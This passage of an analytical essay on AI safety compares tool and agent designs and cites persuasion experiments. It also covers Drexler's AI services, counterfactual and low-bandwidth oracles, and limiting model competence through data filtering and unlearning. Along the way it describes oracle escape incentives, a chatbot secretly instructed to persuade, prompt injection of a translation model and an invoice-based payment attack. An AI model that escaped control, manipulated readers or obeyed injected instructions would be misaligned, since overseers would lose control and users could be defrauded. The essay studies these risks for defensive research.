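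A tool can get part of this benefit by displaying the next test for a technician to run. Many of Gwern's other examples are choices that affect only the program itself, such as which part of an image to examine more closely. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, first learned to predict human moves and then became superhuman by playing against itself on a simulated board. A program trained this way could still advise a human player without making the moves itself, so learning by acting doesn't require permission to act once the program is in use.

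Gwern also offers a "trivial proof" that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can choose to only communicate, as a tool does, so it can always match a tool, and it can do better when taking other actions helps.

The step about options is correct, for the same reason that removing an action can never enlarge the set of reachable outcomes. But a program does not always find the best available strategy. Gwern addresses this by assuming that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act, and a time horizon long enough for the benefits of exploring to exceed the losses.

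Both assumptions hold in Go, where a program can lose as many practice games as its computers have time for, but they are doubtful in a hospital. An agent that adjusts doses learns by making mistakes on patients, and it may never see enough cases of a rare condition to learn to leave the dose alone. A tool that advises a doctor from existing records could outperform the agent there for years.

The proof also concerns only the best possible result. By the same reasoning, if an agent can follow every strategy open to a tool and others too, its worst possible result is at least as bad as the tool's. An advocate of bounded interfaces could therefore accept Gwern's proof in full and still give up the extra performance to rule out some disasters.

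### The reader as a route to the world

A system that can only write can still bring about anything its text can get readers to do with their hands, accounts and passwords. Even Google Maps has effects this way, because drivers follow its routes, and Gwern notes that their combined response can make the traffic in an area much worse. How much a system can do through its readers depends partly on how persuasive its text is, and two papers published in 2026 report experiments on this.

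*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a human or an AI system, and rated it again. The median conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted about a neutral topic.

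Compared with the control group, random members of the public moved opinion by 4.7 points and elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved it by 8.3. The AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The debaters had chosen the topics, had been paid to prepare for about eight hours and could win a £1,000 bonus. Forty-three of them then spent another eight hours with a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them. Afterwards they moved opinion by 9.7 points, still 4.1 less than the AI.

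The fourth study measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to an AI system or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity. The canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

The speed and length of the AI's messages explained much of its advantage. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Narrowing the interface therefore made the system less persuasive without changing the underlying model, as the bounded-interface view predicts. However, the constrained AI was still as persuasive as the best-prepared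 humans in the experiment.

Participants could barely tell when their partner was making things up, which bears directly on Karnofsky's third premise. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation with how strongly people felt that their partner had lied, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. A company that spends a month examining a plan with its own experts is much better placed to spot false claims than these paid volunteers were in a short chat, but it will not spend a month on every answer.

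The AI's effect on opinion also faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 by the time Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. Fading matters less if the aim is to get someone to do one thing, such as donate money or disclose a password, because they will have done it before the effect fades.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion during ordinary use. They built a chatbot with web search, a voice mode and a phone app, and 3,160 people used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other groups used an unmodified chatbot. At the end, one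 of those groups had a single conversation in which a chatbot argued openly against their view.

The researchers treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote. Eight weeks of covert argument moved the vote by about 1 percentage point, which is within the margin of error. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On the full attitude scale, the effect was 0.034 standard deviations for the covert argument and 0.36 for the open conversation.

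The covert chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income and did so in about 3.4% of conversations. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to prompt it, 40% of users never encountered the subject. When the chatbot did raise it, it wrote a median of 54 words on the subject, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Among people the chatbot did argue with, the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations. Users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

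These results are reassuring about a chatbot that slips opinions into recipes and travel plans. They are less reassuring about an adviser, because someone who asks a system whether to approve a merger has already raised the subject and wants a long answer. The exchange is like the open conversation in length and focus, although the user expects help rather than an argument. Velez and colleagues also deliberately kept their instructions mild and did not train the model to persuade. Neither team tested whether a system could talk its operators into giving it wider access, which is what Armstrong and Yudkowsky feared. Getting an engineer to break a security rule is much harder than changing someone's opinion or their decision about a few pence.

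### Advice that does not aim at its own acceptance

If persuasion is the danger, developers could try to build advisers that are not optimised to persuade. According to *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a developer can optimise advice either for the results it actually produces or for the results it would produce if the client accepted it.

Suppose a manager can move to a new warehouse, which would be worth $100,000 to the company, or repair the old one, which would be worth $60,000. If an adviser describes both options honestly, the manager has a 20% chance of accepting the move and a 90% chance of accepting the repair. An adviser optimised for results multiplies each option's value by its chance of acceptance, so the move scores $20,000 and the repair $54,000. But if the adviser could raise the move's chance to 95% by hiding its drawbacks, the move would score $95,000, and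 the highest-scoring advice would be to recommend it deceptively.

An adviser of the kind Drexler proposes scores each option as if the manager had already accepted it. The move scores $100,000 and the repair $60,000 whatever the chance of acceptance, so hiding the drawbacks doesn't raise either score. If p is the probability that the client accepts a piece of advice, V its expected value once carried out and V₀ the value of doing nothing, the first adviser maximises pV + (1 − p)V₀ and Drexler's maximises V. Since V doesn't depend on p, Drexler's adviser gains nothing by manipulating the client into accepting. It could also present several options with their costs, benefits and risks, and leave the client to weigh them.

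This is a good answer to the worry that advice must be manipulative to be effective. It does not answer Armstrong's argument about agents, because a plan to turn the adviser into an agent might have a very high V. The plan could also manipulate somebody other than the client. Drexler accepts that avoiding harmful options depends on the quality of the options and of their assessment.

In practice, developers usually see results only from advice that someone took. If the firms that can afford to move warehouses are mostly prosperous, moving will look better in the data than it is. An adviser trained on those data could then gain by wording its advice to appeal to firms that would have done well anyway. The formula assumes that V does not depend on who accepts the advice, but in real data it often does.

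Drexler's main concern is that where developers compete for users, the most popular systems may "optimize advice for seduction rather than value", much as news that attracts attention is often false. A developer who trains a model to give the answers customers prefer is optimising p, the probability that the advice is accepted, whether or not anybody intends it.

### Two narrow oracles

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) makes much more pessimistic assumptions. Its oracle has unlimited intelligence but can affect the world only through its answers. The oracle gets the greatest possible reward for escaping, and at least one answer it could give would lead people to release it. The paper proposes two designs that should stay safe even under these conditions.

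*The counterfactual oracle* gets a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Suppose a government asks it to predict next year's wheat harvest. The oracle gives a number, and then a random draw decides whether anyone will read it. Usually the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero and then read the number. Occasionally there is an "erasure", in which no person ever sees the number and an automatic system rewards the oracle for accuracy after the harvest.

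The reward is I × S(F, o), where I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the true harvest, and o is the oracle's answer. S is a *proper scoring rule*, a formula whose expected value is highest when o equals the expected value of F. One such rule is −(F − o)², which penalises an answer by the square of its error. The oracle can't increase its reward by manipulating people, because the reward is zero whenever they can read the answer. It does best by reporting the harvest it expects if nobody reads the forecast. Because it must answer before the draw that decides whether the answer is erased, people get the same forecast when there is no erasure.

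In a small experiment, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a simple neural network as a counterfactual oracle to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When the prediction stayed secret, each company made a fixed profit. When the prediction was public, investors reacted, and the profit became 70% of the fixed figure plus 60% of the prediction. For a company with a fixed profit of 6, the trained oracle predicts 6, and publishing that number raises the actual profit to 7.8. An oracle rewarded for public accuracy would do better to predict 10.5, because publishing that number would raise the profit to exactly 10.5. The counterfactual oracle has no incentive to choose predictions that make themselves true, but its published forecasts are wrong wherever people respond to them.

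Forecasting what would happen if nobody read the forecast is useful for warnings. A government that asks about next year's epidemics wants to know what would happen without a warning, so that it can try to prevent it. But an automatic system must be able to score the answer without anyone having read it. The oracle can therefore predict whether a medical treatment works only if doctors would test that treatment anyway during an erasure. It cannot usefully propose a treatment nobody has thought of, because after an erasure nobody would know to try it. The operators also lose an answer with each erasure, and they must not put the question to a second oracle, because they might act on its forecast, and the first oracle's forecasts depend on nobody doing so. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which no answers are lost, because erasures happen only inside the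 model that the system uses for planning.

*The low-bandwidth oracle* can choose only from a short list of answers that its operators believe to be safe, in the extreme case just yes or no. The answer that would lead to its release is not on the list, so the oracle cannot give it, however intelligent it is. A list can also be useful when nobody can specify the correct answer in advance. For example, a funder choosing among research projects could fund the oracle's choice and another picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out.

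This oracle cannot explain its choice or propose anything its operators did not list. Its answers can also be self-fulfilling, because people read and act on them. If it names the share that will rise most next week, investors may buy it and make it rise. Armstrong and O'Rourke advise against questions where an answer can make an unlikely result likely. Even a single "yes" has serious consequences if the question is whether to launch a missile.

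Splitting a longer answer between several oracles can defeat a limit on answer length. Suppose the operators are confident that five bits of information, enough for 32 different answers, are safe. To get an answer with 1,024 possibilities, they ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. Unless the operators can check and reward the first half before starting the second, the two oracles could together produce a dangerous ten-bit message. For the same reason, each oracle must optimize only the reward for its current answer.

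The counterfactual oracle can give answers of any length. Its safety comes from its incentives, so it fits the competence-and-resources view. This protection fails if training produces a system with other goals, or if the system can tamper with the automatic scoring. The low-bandwidth oracle relies only on limiting the action space. This works whatever the system's goals are, as long as every answer on the list is safe, but it removes most of the system's usefulness.

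### The forecasts by 2026

Karnofsky argued that a tool should be "our default picture" of how very general AI would work. But by 2026 companies were selling agents that run commands and edit files on their own, and their use was spreading quickly. Gwern's economic forecast was much closer to what happened. Yudkowsky also pointed out in 2012 that most software already acts without a person's approval, as when a computer reallocates its memory or a car corrects a skid.

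Karnofsky was right that the same system can often be run either to act or only to give advice. In their bank simulation, Yu and colleagues gave the same models a transfer tool in some runs and limited them to text in others. But language models write an answer instead of producing the display he imagined, which would list every option beside its score. Any explanation they give is more text for the reader to judge.

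Tools became agents largely because people gradually connected them to other systems for convenience, as Armstrong's commenter had suggested. This does not confirm Armstrong's own argument that the tool's plans would cause the shift. Buyers chose agents because agents finish the work, and they would have had the same reason if advice had been perfectly harmless, so the shift does not show that advice-only systems were unsafe.

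Advice-only use also continued. Hackenburg and colleagues report that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week. Their experiments and those of Velez and colleagues are the best measurements so far of how text alone affects readers. The effects range from almost none to large, depending on whether there is a focused conversation. To compare safety directly, researchers would give the same model the same long tasks, once as an adviser with a person carrying out its plans and once as an agent, and count the harm in each case. The bank simulation comes closest to this, but it had no clerk to accept or refuse the models' advice.

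## Services built for bounded tasks

Only one of the forty sections in Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* is about the argument on honest advice. Most of the report covers systems that do a job themselves, such as translating a document, steering a car or designing a spacecraft, and how developers could limit each system to its job.

Drexler wrote *Reframing Superintelligence* between 2016 and 2018, when many safety researchers pictured advanced AI as a single agent that improves its own program, becomes superhuman in every field and pursues its own goals. He expected AI to develop instead as a growing range of services, and thought this would also be safer. He argued that even a superintelligent system, one that far outperforms people at its task, can stay narrow. Some of his proposals limit a system's actions, but many limit its knowledge or skills.

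### A pool of services

A service is a task that a system performs for a client, either a person or another program. Drexler writes that services deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". A translation program, for instance, receives a page of German and a few seconds of computing time, and finishes when it outputs a page of English. An agent whose goal is to make German literature popular in England has no such end point and could always use more money, time and influence.

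Work on AI risk often starts from the claim that agents with almost any open-ended goal benefit from acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. Drexler answers that a system whose job ends in seconds usually gains nothing from either. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who published a summary of Drexler's report in 2019, notes an exception when either would help the system before the job ends.

A translation service can't design aircraft, but Drexler proposes that a collection of services can gain general ability if some of them develop new services. Suppose a hospital wants a system that reads a new type of scan. One service helps the staff describe the task, and others propose a design, train the system, look for faults and test it before release. The hospital gets a new system, and none of the services that built it has changed its own program. Drexler calls this general capacity a pool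 of functionality, not "a thing or an agent". Once the pool can supply a system for any task, it is as general as an artificial general intelligence (AGI). Drexler said in a 2018 talk that "comprehensive" in "comprehensive AI services" plays the same role as "general" in "AGI".

People can also use separate services to check one another. Several services can propose solutions while others look for flaws, and Drexler thinks it would be hard for services with different knowledge and roles to cooperate in deceiving people. Drexler later developed this idea into "open agency", in which separate models propose, criticise and carry out plans.

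### Keeping a translator to translation

Translation is Drexler's main example of a service that could be both superintelligent and safe. An excellent translator needs to know about chemistry, history, sport and human motives, because people write about all of them. But the job is always to take in one text and return another.

The report describes Google's translation systems of the time, which learned from tens of millions of sentence pairs. One model with 278 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) handled 12 language pairs almost as well as the best models for single pairs. It formed similar internal representations of sentences with the same meaning in different languages, so it had apparently learned something about meaning. The examples, the scoring and the limits on computing power defined its task, without a formal definition of translation or a rule against doing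 other things.

Drexler argues that such a system would remain a translator, starting from the difference between learning and competence. People call a child intelligent for learning quickly, and an expert intelligent for already performing well. An expert who lost the ability to form long-term memories could still solve hard problems. AI developers routinely separate learning from competence by training a model and then releasing copies that do not change in use. They can test this fixed version thoroughly and later replace it with a better one trained on experience from all the copies. Freezing a model stops its competence from growing during use, but does not limit the competence it already has.

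Shah thinks this misses what worries most researchers, which is a system that learns or plans while in use. A model with fixed parameters can do both if it has learned how to plan and can write to an external memory. Coding agents in 2026 can edit files, so they can save notes during one task and use them in the next without any change to their parameters.

Drexler also argues that optimising a system for one task removes its other abilities, just as a car built for racing can't carry a busload of passengers. Suppose developers score a translator by its quality minus its running cost. If knowing chemistry adds three points of quality and one point of running cost, training will tend to keep that knowledge. If an ability to plan road journeys adds the same running cost but no quality, training will tend to remove it. The harder the developers optimise, the less spare capacity remains, and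 Drexler argues that components built this way would have none left for planning world domination.

Stronger optimisation can make an AI system safer, rather than more dangerous as is commonly feared, but only if the task is bounded in space, time and scope, and the scoring penalises the use of computing power and unwanted side effects. For a translation system scored this way, an elaborate plan to break out of a computer scores badly because finding it takes computing power that could have gone into translation. Stronger optimisation gives no such protection if the task is to make as much money as possible.

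Developers can also limit a system by controlling what information enters and leaves it. The system can't output a fact that was missing from its training data and everything it later received, unless it can infer that fact. Inference has limits, since nobody could work out a Wikipedia article from knowing physics but no language. A system that lacks a fact can't pass it to other components, even in a code that people can't read. Developers can erase a system's memory between jobs as well.

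Giving a system an outside resource can limit it too. If a translator can consult an efficient dictionary service during training, it gains little from developing its own, and people can record each request it makes. Drexler imagines a system that organises food production. Its requests to services for preparing and delivering food would look normal, but a request to a service that makes nerve poisons could trigger a warning.

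Drexler distinguishes two ways of keeping a system narrow. Developers can restrict what it knows, or they can let it know a great deal and train it to use that knowledge for one task. A superintelligent translator would need the second approach, because translation requires too much knowledge for restricting information to be the main protection. Its safety would depend on how well the training kept it to the task and on an interface that returns only text.

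### What Drexler's controls limit

The report lists six controls that developers can apply without understanding a system's internal workings. Drexler adapted the list from his 2015 paper *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, in which he looked for ways to use superintelligent problem-solving before researchers had a full solution to the dangers of superintelligent agents.

| Control | What developers do | What it limits |
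|---|---|---|
| Knowledge metering | Choose what information the system receives | The range of its information |
| Model distillation | Train a smaller model to reproduce a larger one's results | The amount of its information |
| Checkpoint and restart | Return the system to a saved earlier state | What it retains from past jobs |
| Focused curricula | Train it on material for one task | Its competence at other tasks |
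| Composition of specialists | Combine narrow systems to do complex work | The competence each part needs |
| Optimisation as a constraint | Penalise wasted resources and side effects | Its off-task competence and tendencies |

The six work on information, competence and, to some extent, goals, without removing any action from the list that operators offer. According to the competence-and-resources view, lasting safety has to come from working on those three things.

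Other parts of the report describe limits on actions. Drexler expects developers to define each task by its purpose, scope of action, resources and permissible side effects. Software for self-driving cars drives particular cars, and a system that studies cancer would run experiments in particular laboratories. He also expects services to communicate through defined interfaces, as ordinary software does. The report therefore only partly supports the bounded-interface view. Its services have narrow interfaces, but Drexler's confidence that they would stay safe at a superintelligent level rests in large part on their having little competence outside their tasks.

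A narrow task can itself be harmful. Drexler's report mentions XiaoIce, a chatbot trained in part to form supportive emotional relationships with people while making conversations as long as possible. It does this very well, and Drexler treats the absorption of human attention as one of the dangers of such skills. The system can cause this harm just by producing text, without any ability outside its task.

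### One model for many tasks

Drexler wrote that competence far from a system's task, such as a translation system's ability to guide vehicles, would be "reliably absent". Later language models count against this prediction. OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, an early general-purpose language model, a month after his report. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (2023) argues that the report neglected *foundation models*, large models trained on very broad data and then adapted to many tasks. The report had left the impression that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task in the economy.

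Drexler largely accepted this. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* (2023), he wrote that he had "envisioned specialized systems providing specialized services". Instead, a single technology could translate, summarise, hold a conversation, answer medical questions and write code.

Google's own translation service later became a direct test of the premise. The Decoder's *The new Gemini-based Google Translate can be hacked with simple words* reports that Google switched the service to Gemini, its family of general-purpose models, in late 2025. Some users then got the new Advanced mode to chat instead of translating. Android Central's *Google Translate’s latest upgrade surprised everyone by turning into a chatbot* explains that the underlying model can't always distinguish text to translate from instructions to follow. The older Classic mode did not have this problem.

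The translator's new mode could also hold a conversation. Neither article measures how often this happened, and it is mostly a curiosity, but one clear case is enough to show that a system built for one task cannot be relied on to lack competence at others.

The main mistake in Drexler's optimisation argument was to assume that every extra ability makes a translator more expensive. A company that already has a general model has paid for its other abilities. Suppose such a model costs $100 million to train and the company uses it in 50 products. Each product's share is $2 million, so a separate translation model that costs $5 million to train would be more expensive unless it saved at least $3 million in running costs. Drexler used similar arithmetic in the report to explain why developers would train one model and copy it to many self-driving cars, and sharing a model across many tasks saves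 money in the same way.

The pressure he described still exists. The 2023 update cites research in which much smaller models, trained for specific tasks, outperformed large general ones. A developer may therefore be able to build a translator that can do nothing else, perhaps by filtering its training data or removing skills afterwards. But an operator can't assume that a system lacks an ability just because its job doesn't require it.

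General models also weaken an argument that Shah made on Drexler's behalf. A commenter on Shah's summary had objected that any box for an AI system is full of holes, and that its builders cannot recognise them all. Shah replied that, on Drexler's assumptions, a system becomes good at something only through experience. So a service would have to try to escape several times before it became skilled at escaping, and training would discourage those attempts because they did not help with the task. This is a good reply for a system that has learned only one task. But a general model that writes code has already learned many of the relevant skills, for legitimate reasons, before anyone gives it a narrow job.

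### A general model in a narrow role

The best defence of Drexler's proposal is that a service can be narrow even if the model behind it isn't. He makes this argument himself in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*. Developers can adapt a general model to one role with further training and written instructions, and he thinks the model's generality makes this easier. He describes the resulting focus on the task as "flawed, but bounded". Operators can add limits that don't depend on the model's training, such as a fixed output format, a time limit, no memory between jobs and no passwords.

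The translation case gives this defence some support. When the model chatted instead of translating, users still received only text. Training had failed to keep the model to its task, but the model still had no way to send e-mail or move money.

However, this defence gives up the protection that low competence provided when the interface failed. A specialist translator has a small R_c, because it could do little with extra actions or resources even if someone left them within reach. A general model is competent enough to use many of them, so its R_c can come much closer to R. The operator then has to make R itself small by limiting the actions on offer and the resources around the system.

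Suppose the furniture maker uses a translator for foreign invoices and accidentally connects it to a command line on the machine that holds the bank credential. A fraudulent invoice contains an instruction to pay a stranger. A specialist translator would almost certainly just translate the instruction, while a general model might carry it out. Suppose also that this mistake affects one installation in 1,000, and the fraud then succeeds 1% of the time with the specialist and 90% with the general model. The chance of a loss is 1 in 100,000 with the specialist and about 1 in 1,100 with the general model. For the general model to be as safe as the specialist, the company would have to make the mistake 90 times less often with it.

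The defence also means that developers can infer much less from controlling information, because what a client sends a model is little guide to what it knows if it has learned from a very broad collection of text. Checks between services may become weaker too. Drexler replies that developers can make copies of a model differ through training and instructions, and need not give them memory or let them communicate. But a proposer and a critic that run on the same model with different instructions may still share blind spots, which is less likely for two separately trained systems.

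This revised form of Drexler's proposal depends much more on the bounded-interface view than the original did. The model behind a narrow interface no longer has narrow abilities, so the case for safety rests on the interface, the resources the model can reach and how reliably it keeps to its role.

### Whether services can compete with agents

Drexler argued that companies would have little reason to build a general agent if services could do everything it could do. Richard Ngo (2019), in *Comments on CAIS*, found the early part of this forecast plausible. He expected services to replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before any single system could do nearly everything. But he thought unified agents would eventually overtake services, because powerful services are hard to make safe individually and weak ones are hard to combine into a system that can compete with a unified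 agent.

Ngo argues that many complex tasks don't divide neatly. While writing his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, update it and draw on a wide range of background knowledge. He could not see how one service would understand the ideas while another wrote the essay. Different tasks also use many of the same mental abilities, so it may be more efficient to combine those abilities in one system that can pick up new tasks quickly, as people do.

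Shah reached a similar conclusion from the history of machine learning. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained as a whole had overtaken systems that engineers assembled from separate parts. He expected services to come first because structured approaches need less computing power. Integrated systems would then, he expected, gradually replace the services as computing power, data and model size increased.

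In an exchange that Shah published, Drexler replied that a unified agent looks simpler only because its complexity is hidden. An agent that can do everything still needs all the abilities that separate services would have, and a way to coordinate them. By 2023 he had conceded that language models "significantly (but not decisively)" undercut this argument, because they combine a wide range of functions in one system.

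Their disagreement leaves room for a single integrated system that does bounded tasks, as an alternative to both a collection of specialists and a dangerous agent. Shah came to separate whether a system is integrated and opaque from whether it pursues long-term goals. A general model that translates a page and stops, for example, is integrated in his sense but is not an agent with long-term goals. He was confident that integrated systems would perform better, and he thought it reasonable to expect them to remain specialised for bounded tasks. Even so, he worried that training might produce a system that internally pursued a goal of its own.

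Drexler's later writing emphasises combinations of models. *Orchestrating Intelligence* (Drexler, 2025) describes systems in which some models direct specialised agents, so that "even being a generalist becomes a specialized role". In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, an overview of his recent work, he says that systems with several AI components have become dominant and that coordinating them has become central. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *Import AI 441* (2026) that Drexler foresaw, before ChatGPT, that people would first meet powerful AI as a set of interacting services rather than as one inscrutable agent.

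A commenter on *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* had argued the opposite in 2023, writing that Drexler expected millions of AI systems but development was moving towards one huge system that acts as a unit. Both descriptions fit part of what happened, because companies can assemble a product from several components that all run on the same general model. This arrangement improves safety only if the components differ in what they know or what they can access, because copies with the same passwords can each do as much damage as a single system.

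Ngo also expected people to lose their roles in systems of services, for much the same reason that Gwern expected agents to replace tools. If a chief executive can't improve on the strategy one service proposes or on the way another carries it out, the company has little reason to keep the executive. It might then combine its services into one system that makes decisions and acts, with an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

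Ngo nevertheless thought a superintelligence made of services was much less likely to cause a catastrophe than a unified agent, so he argued that researchers should concentrate on the agent. Cutting a 50% risk by a tenth removes five percentage points of risk, while cutting a 5% risk by nine tenths removes only four and a half. A company deciding what to install, however, can choose the system with the lower risk.

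### Assembling services into an agent

People could make a general agent by joining services together, even if nobody sets out to build one. Wei Dai, commenting on Shah's summary, asked why someone couldn't connect a service that makes plans to one that carries them out, and then connect both to the internet. The planner might be bounded in the sense that it produces one plan and stops, but a plan to cure cancer could still include deceiving anyone who might interfere, or even causing human extinction.

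Shah answered that a dangerous goal would then be in the plan, where people could find it more easily than if it were in the service that produced the plan. They could read the plan, or check it with a model that predicts what people would approve of. Dai had anticipated that someone in a hurry might remove these checks and have the planner write for a machine instead of a human reader.

Another commenter, Peter McCluskey, thought Drexler would consider "cure cancer" too broad a task to give to software, and would want people to divide it into narrower tasks. Senior decision-makers might still have a strategic planner, but they would restrict who could use it. McCluskey pointed out that this assumes fairly responsible organisations will have powerful services well before anyone else, and called the assumption one of the weakest parts of Drexler's analysis.

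Ngo described how the problem could arise without a reckless user. Someone has to combine narrow services to perform new tasks, and another service could do this. This overseer would need to understand the world broadly and follow complex plans for as long as they took. If it had goals of its own, it could use all the other services to pursue them. Ngo expected Drexler to reply that the overseer would itself consist of bounded services, which again raises the question of whether such a divided system could compete with a unified one.

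Drexler concedes in the original report that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. He warns that connected services might develop unintended agent-like behaviour, and that people might deliberately build systems to make as much money as possible. He also says general agents are likely to appear "unless actively prevented", partly because advanced services would make them easier to build. In 2023 he added that, given language models, such agents seemed more accessible than he had thought.

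By 2026, Dai's combination of a planner, an executor and an internet connection was an ordinary product, the coding agent. Suppose a company first asks one to fix a single bug within an hour, in a copy of one program, with $20 of computing power. That is a service by Drexler's definition. The company then lets it fix any bug it finds during the week, and later asks it to keep the website running and rent more servers when necessary. The model and its command line stay the same throughout. No one could say which step turned the service into an agent, but by the end the deadline, the budget and the restriction to one program are all gone.

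## Limiting competence

Limits around a model, such as a deadline or a budget, can erode without anyone deciding to make the system dangerous. A developer can instead limit the model itself, so that it lacks the skill or knowledge a harmful act would require. In the earlier notation, the developer lowers c, the system's competence, and hopes that R_c stays small even if R grows.

### How developers limit competence

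Models tend to get better at almost everything as developers train them with more computing power and data. A developer can limit competence by stopping before its models reach a general level of ability it considers dangerous. It doesn't have to know which ability would cause trouble, but it gives up useful abilities along with harmful ones. It may also stop too late. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that the relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale.

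One developer's decision to limit competence doesn't bind the others. In May 2026, experts met in Singapore to discuss priorities for AI safety research. The resulting document, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, puts the best models that anyone can download 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. If only one leading company stopped making its models more competent, others could reach its level within about a year. A company can also slow down without stopping. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing their reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) to improve safety. Slower training delays a rise in competence but doesn't limit how competent a model can eventually become.

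One way to limit a system's competence is to train it for a single domain. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, learned from data about proteins. It is extremely good at this but cannot write an e-mail or break into a computer. Drexler expected the same of a translator optimised only for translation. General models have made this approach less attractive for language tasks, but it still works for problems that have their own data and don't require broad knowledge of the world.

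*Leaving out dangerous data.* Before training a general model, the developer removes material on a dangerous subject from the training text. The model still learns subjects such as history, cookery and programming, but it never reads the dangerous facts.

*Removing an ability after training.* The developer trains a finished model further so that it stops displaying the unwanted ability. Researchers often call this unlearning. One method, *circuit breaking*, changes the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. The extra training pushes the pattern of numbers for harmful text at right angles to the original pattern, to scramble the information it carried, while keeping the patterns for harmless text as they were. Training a model to refuse harmful requests instead changes the model's tendencies and leaves its knowledge in place.

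Autonomy, or how long a system can work without a person's decision, depends only partly on competence. A model that loses track of a project after two days can't run it for a month, whatever its permissions. But an operator can make a more competent model stop for approval every hour. In June 2026, METR (2026), a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, judged that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. Developers were not trying to preserve such limits. The Singapore experts observed that agents' autonomy had risen as companies released more agents.

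### Why an absent ability might last

A sandbox protects people only while it is configured correctly, and a password only until somebody leaks it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which the company told its models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. A model that lacks an ability still lacks it after such a mistake, which is the main reason to expect limits on competence to last longer than limits on an interface.

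The advantage of limiting competence grows with the number of installations. Suppose a company runs 300 sandboxes, each with a 1% chance of a serious misconfiguration in a given year. The chance that at least one fails that year is about 95%. These failures matter much less if the model can't perform the harmful act. But all 300 sandboxes contain the same model, so if the developer is wrong about the missing ability, the error affects all of them.

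How well limited competence protects after a mistake also depends on what the mistake gives the system access to. A leaked bank password gives it access to money but doesn't add to its knowledge of viruses. An open internet connection gives it access to manuals, ready-made programs and other models, which may supply what the developer left out. Sharkey and colleagues made the same point with the example of a model that can't add large numbers but can find an online calculator.

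Limiting an AI system's competence therefore protects people only if the system really lacks the ability in question, the ability is hard to train back in, and nobody supplies it from outside.

### An experiment with filtered training data

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues from the research group EleutherAI, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tested whether leaving a dangerous subject out of a model's training data keeps knowledge of it out of the model. They were mainly concerned with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and change. People had undone earlier safeguards on such models with at most a few hundred steps of further training, each of which adjusts the model's parameters once.

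The team trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They wanted to keep out biology that could help someone make a weapon. As a harmless stand-in for dangerous material, they used the knowledge that WMDP-Bio measures. This public multiple-choice test covers subjects such as virology and the genetic engineering of viruses.

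A language model compiled a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on these subjects. The strong filter removed training documents that contained at least two of the terms, which were 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. A weaker filter used the same list in the main phase, but in the final phase a second program reviewed the flagged documents and kept those it classified as harmless, so the filter removed about 5% of the documents in that phase. The reviewing program needed less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

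Measuring ignorance was also difficult. On the public test, always picking the longest of the four answers would score 46%, while random guessing would score 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The team saw no decline in the abilities they tested outside biology, which included general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

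The team then tried to put the knowledge back by training the filtered models on two passes through the 24,453 documents, a total of about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this retraining as models protected by existing methods that developers apply after training.

In another test, retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text unrelated to the subject quickly undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores. The Wikipedia text could hardly have taught a model the missing biology, so the circuit-broken models had almost certainly retained the knowledge that came back, while the filtered models had much less to recover.

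O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 steps is not much training. It took about 17 hours on two processors, which costs around $100 at an assumed $3 per processor per hour, and used less than a thousandth as much text as the model's original training. Good training text is much harder to get. The public test's creators reported spending over $200,000 on their datasets and questions, and O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and considerable expert help. Filtering therefore makes a dangerous ability more expensive to restore, and how much more depends on how hard the relevant documents are to find.

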